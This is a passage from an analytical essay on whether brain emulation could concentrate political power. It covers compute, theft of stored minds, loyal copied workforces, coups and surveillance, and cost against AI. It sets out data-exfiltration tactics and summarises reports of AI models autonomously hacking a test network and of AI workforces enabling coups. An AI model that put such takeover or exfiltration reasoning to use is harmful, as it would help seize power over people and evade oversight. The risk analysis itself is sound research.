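| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1.1 million | 27 | 55 | 111 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The country shares differ a little when researchers count where chips end up instead of who owns them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. By either count, the American government has legal authority over most of the hardware an emulation project would need, and could use that authority to regulate such a project.

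The companies that build the leading AI models often rent their computing hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that these two firms and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most 200 copies at 20,000 chips each. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. A company could run emulations without owning any chips, although the hardware's owner could switch off the machines or refuse to renew the lease.

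Running 250 emulations would take all the chips that Google divides among its own AI research, its products and its cloud customers. Each copy would have to be worth more than the ordinary AI work it displaced. A realistic C for a commercial project is therefore much smaller than the owner's total, though a government in an emergency might take over a larger share.

### Whether computers or science arrive last

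The size of the first emulated population depends on which part of the technology is finished last. If cheap computers are already available when researchers solve the final scientific problem, the first project can start a large population at once. If the science is ready first, the project may afford only one slow copy, and the population then grows as computers become cheaper. Rivals and governments have much more time to respond in the second case.

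Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures for brain emulation. Each simulation randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Computing was ready last in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With older computer price data, computing was last in only 32% and neuroscience in 51%, so these shares are weak evidence about what will happen. Sandberg also describes the inputs as personal guesses.

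The number of emulations a million dollars could run depended heavily on whether computing, scanning or neuroscience came last. When computing came last, a million dollars was enough for at most one emulation, and sometimes for only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it was typically enough for fewer than a thousand, but in the top quarter of futures it could run several billion or more, and in the top tenth at least 10^16. Sandberg is unsure how plausible such cases are. The most extreme ones arise when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and computers have had decades to improve.

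The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing is the bottleneck, working emulations of small animals would probably appear well before a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after years of little apparent progress. If scanning is last, Sandberg expects that projects might use a few brains as templates for many emulations. One owner's choice of people matters most in that situation.

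Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, since the initial population of emulations would then be larger. A larger population would help guard against concentrated power only if it came from many different people, rather than consisting of, say, a thousand copies of one loyal official.

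Today's chips support the main argument. If the science of emulation were finished in December 2026, Google could run at most a few hundred copies, and a million dollars would buy about 0.16% of the hardware needed for one. That percentage is near the bottom of Sandberg's range for futures in which computing power is the last requirement to be met. His model counted only processing power, on the assumption that computers would have enough storage many years earlier. Fast memory now appears to be the tighter limit, so computing may delay emulation for longer than in the model.

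But the science is far from finished, while the computing stock keeps growing. Schons's hopeful date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If the stock doubled only every two years from now on, far more slowly than it does now, it would be about a thousand times larger by the end of 2046. That would be enough to run two million copies at 20,000 chips each. The early, gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg preferred may therefore no longer be possible unless scanning and neuroscience advance faster or computing nearly stops growing.

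Even if brain emulations arrive early, the number of copies might not keep growing gradually. A successful distillation method could cut the number of chips per copy several hundredfold, and the owner could install it as a software update without buying hardware. The company could then go from 250 copies to 100,000 before anyone outside it noticed a change in its data centers.

The argument about speed leaves out a drawback of early emulation, which is that only governments and the richest companies can run any copies when each one needs $640 million worth of computers. Cheaper computers would let the first project start with more copies, but would also let more rivals run their own once they had a working emulation. The risk to political power may be greatest in between, when one project can already run a large workforce of copies and nobody else has a working emulation.

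## Emulation software, stored minds and the risk of theft

How long a project could remain the only one with a working emulation depends mainly on its software. A rival has to buy or build scanners and chips, but the functional model and the stored minds are files, and a rival who copies them skips years of research and a scan costing billions of dollars.

### How long the software could stay secret

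The functional model would be expensive to work out because it requires recordings from living brains, but the finished model would probably take up little space. Even if it filled a terabyte, enough to include large neural networks that infer synapse strength from images, it could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Rivals might also discover the rules on their own, since laboratories publish much of their research. They would learn from a convincing demonstration that the problem can be solved, and could then hire some of the people who solved it.

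Secrecy also depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the files, deliberately or by losing a password. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 63%. With 20 people it is about 10%, rising to 63% over ten years. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but a careful project could plausibly keep its secret for a few years, though probably not for a decade. Replacing human staff with copies of one trusted engineer might extend that period.

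A project that rents its computers also runs the risk that their owner may be able to read its files. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records the views of a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Eckersley noted that companies often encrypt data on its way to a cloud server but leave it unencrypted while the server processes it. Some newer chips, including the H100, can shield data in use from the machine's administrator, but the project would still have to trust the chip's maker.

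### How long it takes to copy a mind

A stored mind is much larger than the functional model. The table shows how long a thief would take to copy one at Schons's size estimates of 1 and 3 petabytes, if the thief can use the whole connection.

| Connection speed | 1 petabyte | 3 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 9 days | 28 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
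| 400 gigabits per second | 5.6 hours | 17 hours |

Large data centers have connections at the faster end of the table, but a sudden transfer of petabytes might set off an alarm. A thief could instead use a tenth of the capacity of a 10-gigabit link and copy the data over nine months. A saved state does not change while it is being copied, so slow copying works just as well if nobody notices.

Someone inside the building could copy the larger mind onto hard drives without using the network. It would fit on a hundred 30-terabyte drives, which together would weigh about 70 kilograms. Copying would take about a day and a half if the thief could fill all the drives at once.

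Later thefts from the same project could be faster. Training a copy for a new job might take its owner years, but if the training changed 1% of the copy's synapses, a thief who already had the untrained mind would need to steal only those changes. They would take up about 30 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second link can carry in three days.

The thief then needs hardware to run the mind, and few thieves could afford the $640 million worth that one copy needs. An intruder could avoid that cost by taking over the data center where the mind already runs. Anyone who controlled the software that starts and stops the copies could operate them without moving any files.

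### Eckersley and Sandberg's argument about security

This second kind of theft, of computing time, is central to Eckersley and Sandberg's argument. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes on Eckersley's interview, an emulation could turn extra computers directly into copies of itself that share its goals and need little management, so a thousand times the resources could bring a thousand times the capacity. A billionaire who manages people badly, by contrast, will probably fail to build an effective organization, however much they spend. Stolen computers would therefore matter much more than they do today. An attacker who seized a data center could delete the copies running there and fill the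 undamaged hardware with its own workers, some of whom could plan the next attack.

Eckersley warned that emulations with reason to fear a rival group might attack first because waiting would be dangerous, and that the fighting might escalate unexpectedly. Even purely defensive preparations could look like the start of an attack. The forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* gives the title of one scenario in Eckersley and Sandberg's paper as "The Attacker Always Wins".

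Eckersley and Sandberg think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, probably because many groups could then run emulations and none could take over the others' machines. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", they think openness may be more dangerous. Anyone who broke into a data center would already have software to run on it, whereas secrecy would limit the number of attackers who could do this, at least until the software leaked.

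Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be made secure enough, and on that basis they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software. A project could release its functional model and still keep every scanned person's file private. Rivals could then emulate their own volunteers without getting access to those files.

Openness has a drawback that better security would not remove. If partial emulations speed up AI, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, publishing every step would give them to more developers sooner.

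Supporters of emulation tend to be less worried. *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* (Wong, 2024), published by Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes the technology, predicts that early emulation will be open-source and closely watched by experts. Wong adds that anyone running emulations for a destructive purpose would stand out through their power use and hardware purchases. That is a fair point while each copy draws 17 megawatts. But Wong makes an exception for people based in the few largest data centers, and relies on constant monitoring there. The people best placed to capture the infrastructure work in those data centers, and some of them may do the monitoring.

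### What thieves could do with a mind

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an imagined economy in which emulations do most of the work. A few let anyone copy and run them, but most fear theft, which could expose their secrets, cost them their investments, and lead to the torture and slavery that Hanson warned of in 1994. Exposed secrets could also endanger many people besides the stolen person. A copy of a security engineer knows how the owner protects its other files, and a copy of a minister knows what the government plans. Hanson also calculates that emulations could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their own time. Frequent backups would help after an accident, but they would also give thieves more files to steal.

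Hanson expects slavery to be possible but not very profitable. Once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and their operators have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware. When wages are close to that cost, an employer who pays no wages saves little, because he still has to pay for the hardware.

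This is less reassuring for the first years of emulation, when only a few minds exist and skilled work still earns far more than it costs to run them. Low wages also give little protection against someone who steals minds for political reasons, because that thief values workers who cannot quit, go to the police or talk to a journalist, even if legally hired workers are cheap.

Trained emulations would be especially attractive to steal. Shulman reasons that a company that improves an emulation must limit copying to recover its costs. Otherwise, copies would multiply until wages barely covered the cost of hardware, and the company would earn little from its improvement. Patents and copyrights might help, but Shulman expects businesses to have a stronger incentive to pirate emulations than any existing software, because emulations would make up a much larger share of their costs.

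Shulman's alternative to legal protection is a group of copies that share the same stable values and refuse to multiply beyond what serves the group. This might stop copies from selling themselves to a competitor. It would be weaker against a thief who had the file. If a loyal copy refused to work, the thief could start another from the same saved state and try a different threat or lie.

*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, compares stored minds to money in a bank, which people trust institutions to protect even though those institutions sometimes fail. Unlike stolen money, a mind can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn of the theft. The article favors encryption, a remote location-finder and a function that erases a stolen mind. Encryption protects a stored file unless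 the thief also gets the key. The location-finder and erase function could fail if the thief ran the mind on a disconnected computer and removed them from the program.

Captive emulations could do little to free themselves. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* argues that democracies are stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government. Emulations on private servers could not revolt, so the commenter doubts that governments would protect their rights for long. A government might not even know that stolen copies existed.

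### Computer security in 2026

In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a large advance in automated hacking. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per run. In April, the institute had seen a model complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

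The test was easier than robbing a well-guarded emulation project would be. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A thief would also have to copy the mind out after breaking in. In five hours, a one-gigabit-per-second connection carries about 2.3 terabytes, less than a thousandth of a 3-petabyte mind. That is more than enough for the functional model, however, and an attacker who only wanted to delete or take over running copies would not need to copy anything out.

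Evidence from real networks is more mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Software makers were then releasing fixes at record rates, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described a rise since September, helped by cheap, capable open models. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked.

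AI also helps defenders. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the same agency says that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. If AI eventually finds most of the serious flaws in existing software, computers could be much safer by the 2040s than today.

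For now, the evidence favors Eckersley and Sandberg's warning about insecure computers over their hope for secure ones. A project that connected its stored minds to an ordinary company network in 2026 should expect a capable attacker to reach them. A project that kept them on disconnected machines, with guards and very few staff, would be much more likely to keep them safe. However, running copies have to communicate with someone to do useful work.

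### Who gains from a leak

A leak would end the leader's monopoly, but only groups with enough computers could use the leaked files. If the software and one mind reached China today, all Chinese companies together could run about 50 copies, against 250 for Google alone. Two or more large powers would then have emulations, and everyone else would still have none. If someone published the files, the other large American cloud companies could run emulations too. Each power might then restrain the others, but more operators would hold copies of the same person, who had agreed to work for at most one of them.

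A leak of the functional model alone would do less harm. Rivals would have to scan their own volunteers, which would take longer but would not involve holding stolen minds captive. Scanning new volunteers would also produce a wider variety of emulated people, with different loyalties.

The expectation of a leak could be dangerous. A leading group that expects to keep its secret for only another year has a reason to use its advantage within that year, and a rival that fears this has a reason to attack first. Weak security can therefore shorten a monopoly but make a seizure of power more likely while the monopoly lasts.

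Bargaining power among the owners of scanners, software and computers would change over time. While only one project has a working functional model, it can make the big computer owners compete for its business, since several companies have enough chips to run its emulations. It loses that advantage after a leak or an independent discovery. Scanners lose much of their value once a few capable minds are in circulation. Every copy needs a computer for as long as it runs, so on present estimates computer owners have the most lasting power.

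If distillation cut the requirement to 33 chips per copy, the hardware would cost about $1 million, which a criminal gang could afford. The distilled mind might take up less than 3 terabytes and so fit on a single hard drive.

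## Copied expert workforces as a substitute for other people's cooperation

Rulers have always had to rely on soldiers, officials, engineers and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to help. An operator of obedient emulations might fill some of those jobs with copies of one expert, and each job filled this way would leave one fewer person who could refuse. How much power the operator gains depends on whose refusal would stop a seizure of power, and on whether copies could do those people's work.

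### Why rulers depend on other people

Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued that rulers have no power of their own. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to rule), the number of people who help, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources, and punishments. All six depend on cooperation, even punishment, because somebody has to make the arrests. If enough people stop cooperating and hold out despite repression, the ruler becomes an ordinary person. Sharp also notes that more detailed control takes more helpers, so a dictator who wants to watch everybody needs more of them than one who only wants to collect taxes.

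Sharp's theory makes refusal sound easier than it often is. Brian Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, points out that when workers walk out of a factory, the company can usually hire others. Technology also matters, since a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to hold out. Emulation would weaken refusal because an owner with spare computers would have replacement workers ready.

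Selectorate theory describes the same dependence more formally. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can keep its members loyal with private favors, but a leader with a large one cannot afford to bribe them all and has to satisfy them with good public policy. Supporters are most loyal when the coalition is small compared with the selectorate, because someone who defects to a rival will probably not get a place in the rival's coalition.

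Suppose a leader needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000, and a rival would pick a new coalition at random. A defector then has a 1% chance of being included. If copies take over the work of 900 supporters, and would work for the rival too, either leader needs only 100 people. The defector's chance falls to 0.1%, while the same budget for favors pays each remaining supporter ten times as much. If selectorate theory is right, copies could strengthen a ruler long before they replaced everyone, by making the remaining supporters easier to keep loyal.

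That is a big assumption. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two concepts are in autocracies, where formal rules for choosing a leader may be missing or meaningless. The example also treats supporters as interchangeable, but the engineers who run the copies would not be. Even if a ruler no longer needed 900 generals and officials, a handful of these engineers might then be able to shut down the government.

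### The coup that nobody would type for

Early on Saturday, March 13, 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin to replace Germany's elected government with a right-wing regime. Their leaders were Walther von Lüttwitz, an army general, and Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official. The president and most of the ministers fled, and the rebels set up machine guns around the city. They gave up on Wednesday evening, 108 hours after they arrived.

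The Global Nonviolent Action Database describes how little the rebels could do in that time. Kapp could not publish his proclamation, partly because the press office could find no typists. When troops occupied two newspapers that supported the government, every printer in Berlin walked out within an hour. Officials at the state bank refused to sign for the money the regime needed, and the representatives it then sent to take it by force also refused. Telegraph clerks ignored the new authorities, and few people would accept posts in the cabinet.

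A general strike completed the coup's defeat. Riddell (2021), in *1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trams, buses and the subway stopped, and German History in Documents and Images records that Berlin's electricity, gas and water failed too. On Monday the regime threatened strike leaders and pickets with death, but the strike spread until it halted nearly all the country's rail traffic. On Tuesday night a battalion in Berlin arrested its own officers. The next morning the city's security police, who had gone along with the coup until then, demanded Kapp's resignation.

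In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) recalls walking out of the Chancellery, where he was a senior official, with its metal stamps in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing decrees looked without them. He attributes the putsch's collapse equally to the workers' resistance, the loyalty of most senior officials and the shallowness of the venture.

Loyal copies would have solved some of Kapp's problems. They could have typed the proclamation, run the press office, sent the telegrams and staffed the ministries. In a modern bank they might have released the money, if they had the right passwords. But they could not have driven the trams or kept the power stations running, and a power cut would have stopped the copies too.

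Refusal had also helped the rebels. Brecht says that Defense Minister Gustav Noske had wanted to fight them on their way in, but his generals, with one exception, advised against it because, they said, the German army does not shoot at the German army. A force of copies loyal to the constitution might have ended the coup on the first morning. Brecht adds that officials faced a harder choice twelve years later, under Papen and Hitler, because the president had appointed both chancellors. People are much less likely to refuse to cooperate with a takeover that follows the legal forms, whether or not emulations exist.

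### Copying one trained expert

Shulman explains how an operator could get the most work out of a single emulated mind. The operator regularly saves the emulation's state and finds the moment when it worked best, rested and undistracted. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that saved state, lets it finish, then deletes it and gives the hardware to the next copy. If a task takes preparation, one copy studies the material first, and the operator saves its new state and starts copies from it that each do part of the work. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, because no copy works tired or needs sleep.

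Restarting a copy would take little time. Each of the 20,000 chips that run it has to reload about 80 gigabytes, which takes 40 seconds from a local drive that reads 2 gigabytes per second.

Training would also be cheap per worker. Renting 20,000 H100s costs about $40,000 an hour, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on whether emulations could help make advanced AI safer. At five times human speed, a year of training takes 73 days and costs about $70 million. Spread over 250 copies made from the trained state, the cost would be about $280,000 each. A ministry that trains 250 people must teach each one separately, and each may come to disagree with it for different reasons.

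Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes two more uses of copying in Hanson's imagined economy. Emulations make short-lived copies of themselves, called spurs, which might exist for a couple of subjective hours to finish one chore. Employers also copy successful teams whole. A ruler could do the same with a working cabinet office, keeping its members' knowledge of each other, instead of assembling a new one from strangers. The reviewer suspects that many copies would object to being erased, which would complicate both uses.

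Even a one-hour task requires some ability to learn. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* One with slightly wrong learning rules might stay coherent but change in personality, much as a person can after long-term drug use. Frequent resets would limit how far such errors build up, so copies may become usable for short tasks before they can hold a job for years. But resets also erase experience. A police chief or negotiator relies on years of knowing particular people, and a fresh copy would have only the notes its predecessors left.

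Shulman also describes a government whose army, police force and bureaucracy are staffed entirely by copies from one saved state. Such a country might be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a war in which the winner loses 90% of its population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a society of copies willing to die for the group could treat the losses as routine deletion and rebuild on captured hardware. If Shulman is right, the public's unwillingness to die would no longer restrain the leaders of such a state.

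Two states that distrust each other could also police a treaty with joint teams of copied experts, any of whom could raise the alarm independently. Regular resets would erase any secrets the inspectors had learned, so each state would have less reason to keep them out.

A trick, bribe or argument that works on one copy in a uniform staff will probably work on all of them, whereas a plotter who wants to corrupt a human ministry has to persuade many different people. Shulman's paper does not discuss this weakness.

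*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar argument about AI systems. The first of its three risk factors is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Today even dictators need people to fight, administer and produce for them, and those people's reluctance to follow illegal orders protects everyone else. If AI systems did this work, a leader could stage a coup without human supporters, and afterwards replace any allies who had helped. Strikes would lose much of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' work.

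Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, since people will press for systems that follow the law. It worries more about gradual steps toward such loyalty. In one scenario, a government facing a foreign threat rushes robot soldiers into service. Their designers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, but have not settled which comes first if the two conflict.

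The two arguments share a structure but differ greatly in scale. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and thinks far faster than people, and estimates that companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Detailed emulations would be only as capable as the people scanned and could run at no more than about five times human speed. All the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 of them.

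### A monitor for every resident

Shulman suggests that a state might run one loyal copy for every other resident, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. A country of 16 million people, roughly the population of East Germany in the 1980s, would need 16 million copies. At 20,000 chips each, they would require 320 billion H100-equivalents, or 8,000 times the estimated world stock of 40 million. At 17 megawatts each, they would draw about 80 times the electricity the world now generates.

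East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used far fewer people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and very roughly 180,000 informers, together one for every 60 residents. The table shows how much computing it would take to replace each group with copies working at human speed. The last column assumes that each copy needs only 33 chips after distillation, which nobody has tried on an emulation.

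| Workforce | Copies | Computing needed at 20,000 chips each | Computing needed at 33 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per resident | 16 million | 8,000 times the world stock | 13 times the world stock |
| Stasi staff and informers | About 270,000 | 135 times | 22% |
| Stasi staff only | About 91,000 | 46 times | 8% |

Copies could work longer and faster than Stasi officers did. A copy that ran at five times human speed and never slept would do 840 hours of work a week, as much as 21 people on a 40-hour week. About 4,300 such copies could do the office work of the entire Stasi staff, but they would still need 87 million H100-equivalents, about twice the world stock. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* cites a forecast that the stock will reach 100 million by the end of 2027, so the world might have enough chips within about a year, though no single owner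 would have enough.

Informers are harder to replace. They were useful because they were colleagues, neighbors and relatives, and people talked freely in front of them. Phones and cameras could give copies some of the same information, but people who know about the surveillance can leave their phones at home.

A realistic regime would watch some people more closely than others. Google's chips could run about 250 copies, which at top speed would provide 210,000 hours of work a week. That is enough to review everything 1,250 people do, day and night, if the regime can record it, or to spend ten minutes a week on each of 1.26 million people. Judges, journalists, army officers and opposition politicians would easily fit within those limits. A few hundred copies could therefore form a fairly dangerous political police, even though they fall far short of Shulman's picture.

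### What a few hundred copies could do

If each copy does the work of 21 people, 250 copies would match a staff of about 5,250. This is probably a generous figure, since much office work involves waiting for other people. Renting the hardware would cost about $88 billion a year, enough to pay each of 5,250 human loyalists almost $17 million a year. Most plotters would surely find paying people easier. Copies would be worth the extra cost only if the ruler feared that people would talk, take a better offer or refuse at the decisive moment.

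Weapons design is one such case. Forethought observes that building up military force is slow and visible today because it takes many people, any of whom might expose it. A design office staffed by 5,000 copies instead of humans would remove many potential whistleblowers, but not the people who supply materials, run the tests and build the weapons. Tests would also take as long as they do now.

Cyber operations suit copies better because the work happens entirely on computers. Copies of one excellent hacker could attack many networks at once, and at five times human speed they might stay ahead of the people trying to stop them. But their potential gains are more limited. Forethought thinks a hacker could seize an army only after the military has deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons. Until then, an attack could cut communications and cause confusion, but soldiers would still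 decide whom to obey.

A small number of copies may matter most in planning a coup. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Coups often succeed by looking unstoppable. The Kapp Putsch looked weak from the first day, with no proclamation, no working press office and hardly any ministers. A few hundred loyal copies could have announcements ready, run the main ministries and answer every wavering commander. With ten-minute calls, 250 copies could speak to 1,500 officers in an hour.

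This makes Sharp's theory less reassuring. A ruler may need millions of people to cooperate in the long run, but a plotter needs far fewer to get through the first few days. The Kapp Putsch, by contrast, failed because the strike began almost at once. Better-organized plotters might have won over more of the army before the strike took hold.

### What copies cannot replace

The 1920 strike would still have hurt a regime full of copies, because automating a regime's offices does not reduce its physical needs. It still needs someone to grow food, drive trains, repair pipes and arrest people. It also needs soldiers or police to hold the streets around the data center, which a planner on a computer cannot do.

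Copies also create new needs for electricity and chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. That hardware could run 85 copies. Workers at the power stations and on the grid could stop them all in an afternoon, unless the owner had its own generators, which would need fuel. Chips also fail over the years, and replacements come from a few very complex factories. The most important of these are in Taiwan, so a coup in Washington or Beijing would not give its leaders control of them.

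Taxpayers would also keep their leverage, at least at first. Forethought compares advanced AI to oil, because governments that live on resource revenue depend less on their citizens and often treat them worse. At present prices, emulations would have the opposite effect, because a regime would have to tax people more heavily to run them. A copy working 840 hours a week at $200 an hour, the memo's figure for a senior professional, would earn about $9 million a year and cost $350 million to run. If a copy needed only 33 chips, the hardware would cost $66 an hour at human speed. Copies could then earn more than they cost, and would start to resemble oil as a source of revenue.

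Public consent is the hardest kind of cooperation for copied experts to replace. Sharp argues that rulers need more than grudging compliance, and that force cannot secure enough help while people deny their right to rule. Copies could write propaganda and identify dissidents, but their obedience would not make anyone else regard the ruler as legitimate. A ruler who needed very little from the population might not care about legitimacy. The people would then have lost their main protection, and how well they lived would depend on the ruler's goodwill.

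Robots could bring that situation closer by doing the physical work. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might push this below $1. The same report says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. An emulation could in principle steer a robot as a remote human pilot does, but the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, so a cheaper robot would hardly reduce the total. Google's 250 copies, each steering one robot, would be a smaller force than most infantry battalions.

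If distillation reduced each pilot to 33 chips, the same company could run about 150,000 pilots, enough for a large army or police force, and a robot with its pilot would cost $84 an hour. The force's owner would still depend on the people who build, repair and supply the machines until other robots could do that work. Robots that ran on ordinary AI would not need emulated pilots.

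## Whether cheaper artificial intelligence makes emulated workers irrelevant

If ordinary AI can do most office work, as well as pilot robots, operators have little reason to pay for emulated people to do these jobs, and a group that wants to replace disobedient officials will use AI. Controlling brain scanners and stored minds would then add almost nothing to the power that comes from controlling AI, which might itself be very dangerous. This is probably the most serious objection to worrying about emulation at all, but it depends on human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the thinking people do at work) arriving before emulation and staying far cheaper.

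In the workshop talk *WBE*, Cannell (2023) stated the economic half of the objection as a rule that emulation, including the scan, must cost no more in total than human-level AI. Cannell also said that some people want emulation so they can go on living, a motive that has little to do with wages.

### Which technology comes first

Hanson expected emulations to start the next economic era in the next century or so. AI has since advanced much faster than brain science. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's hopeful estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

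Recent measurements support the memo's order. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organization METR, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In 2019, GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds. In May 2026, METR added a warning that it could no longer reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an analysis of METR's data, finds that the length has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, it would grow from 16 hours to a month of full-time work in about ten months.

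Eon's *Upload the Human* is far more optimistic, putting human uploads in "Year 2". The company says its software predicts neural firing from anatomy with 70% accuracy, and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem". But predicting how neurons fire is a smaller task than predicting how their connections change with experience, and Eon's scanning is still far too slow for a human brain.

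Human-level AI would shorten the wait for emulation, but some of the work depends on living cells and wet chemistry. Even if such AI arrived tomorrow, researchers would first need a functional model of neurons, so they would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. The memo estimates that they would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them, and up to four if computer simulations cannot replace most of the experiments. This stage would take 3 to 12 months. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing the emulation's behavior with a real mouse's would take two to four months, and the human scan another two to four.

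The steps mostly have to be done in sequence, and their ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment, but gives more than a year as more likely. Even a superintelligent AI might not find a much faster way to scan. The information that distinguishes one brain from another is spread through about 1,200 cubic centimeters of tissue, in details as small as 15 nanometers, and no known method can read it from a living brain. AI would keep improving during that time, so the first emulation would probably compete with AI well beyond human level.

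### What an hour of work costs

The memo's figure of $40,000 an hour for running one copy assumes 20,000 H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each. If the person being emulated is a senior professional who charges $200 an hour, the emulation would cost 200 times as much as the person for the same work at human speed, and 40 times as much at five times human speed. The hourly cost would be $20,000 with 10,000 chips per copy and $80,000 with 40,000.

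Renting chips now costs more than the memo assumed. H100 rentals went for $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, running one copy costs about $55,000 an hour, or 55 to 275 times the professional's rate.

AI prices have been falling. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of reusing information that Anthropic's Claude models had already processed. In November, Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a further 20% cut in the basic price, to $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output.

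The memo's example is a 2,000-word document, which takes a model about 3,000 tokens. Those tokens cost 12 cents at Fable 5.2's price, and an emulation that spent several hours on the same document would cost around a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the reasoning a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 for intelligence but finds it the most expensive to test, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. If the document cost $26.54, an emulation that needed four hours of its own time at top speed would still cost about 1,650 times as much.

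The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 AI models at once, if each model needs 8 to 16 chips. According to the memo, the leading models of 2028 to 2030 will probably be larger, perhaps needing 100 chips each, which would reduce the number to about 200.

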